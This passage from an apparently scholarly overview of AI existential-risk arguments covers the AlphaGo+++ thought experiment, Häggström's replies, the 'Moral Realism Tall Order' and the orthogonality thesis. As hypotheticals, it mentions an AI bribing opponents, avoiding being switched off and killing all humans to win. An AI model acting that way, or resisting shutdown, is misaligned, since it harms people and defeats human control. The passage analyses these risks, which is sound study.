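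Müller and Cannon develop their objection by imagining AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. According to the standard argument, it can work out that it could win by bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently can't work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think this line between thoughts the program can and can't have is arbitrary.

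Häggström replies that "can have" is ambiguous. The program can consider any of these thoughts, but it won't necessarily conclude that they are true. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is not better when it makes no difference to the number of wins, and an intelligent program will see that.

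If "better" instead means something unrelated to Go, such as "causes less suffering", the program might conclude that killing everyone would be worse, but it would have no reason to act on that conclusion. Häggström concludes that the risk argument requires only instrumental reasoning, so "intelligence" can have the same meaning in both premises.

Müller and Cannon anticipate part of this reply. They say defenders of the argument should state and justify the assumption that no goal is really better than another, and should also defend the claim that an AI could know what is right without being moved by it. They concede that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly, so the two sides disagree less about the danger than about how to argue for it. They later presented their argument on LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an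 xrisk valid?*, and asked readers to look for mistakes in it.

### If there are moral truths

Häggström admits that his defence would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the *Moral Realism Tall Order*. He doubts it but doesn't claim to have refuted it. He also acknowledges that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

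He argues that this uncertainty lowers the risk without removing it. If each of the three claims independently has a 50% chance of being true, the probability that all three are true is 12.5%. A 10% risk of catastrophe would then fall to 8.75%, assuming that a moral AI would be safe. That assumption may be wrong, because if morality required as much pleasure as possible, an AI that obeyed it might replace us with something that feels more pleasure from the same amount of matter.

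The Tall Order would also affect answering systems, whose safety depends partly on the idea that a system can know any number of facts without being moved to act. If knowing moral truths compelled every sufficiently intelligent system to act on them, a good enough predictor might acquire an end just by learning what was right. However, Häggström states the claim only for agents, and it is unclear whether it would apply to a system that started with no ends.

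### Possible ends and likely ends

Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it establishes only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then relying on a stronger one to argue that AI is likely to be hostile. Someone could train a dog to bark at every red car, but that doesn't tell us how many dogs do. To estimate the risk, we need to know which ends developers' methods tend to produce.

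Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with comparing an AI's goal to a marble that rolls across a landscape as the AI reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the ground is almost flat and the marble stays nearly anywhere we put it. If the Tall Order is right, the whole landscape slopes down to a single point. There may also be several hollows, in which case developers would have to find out which are good for people and start the marble close enough to one of those.
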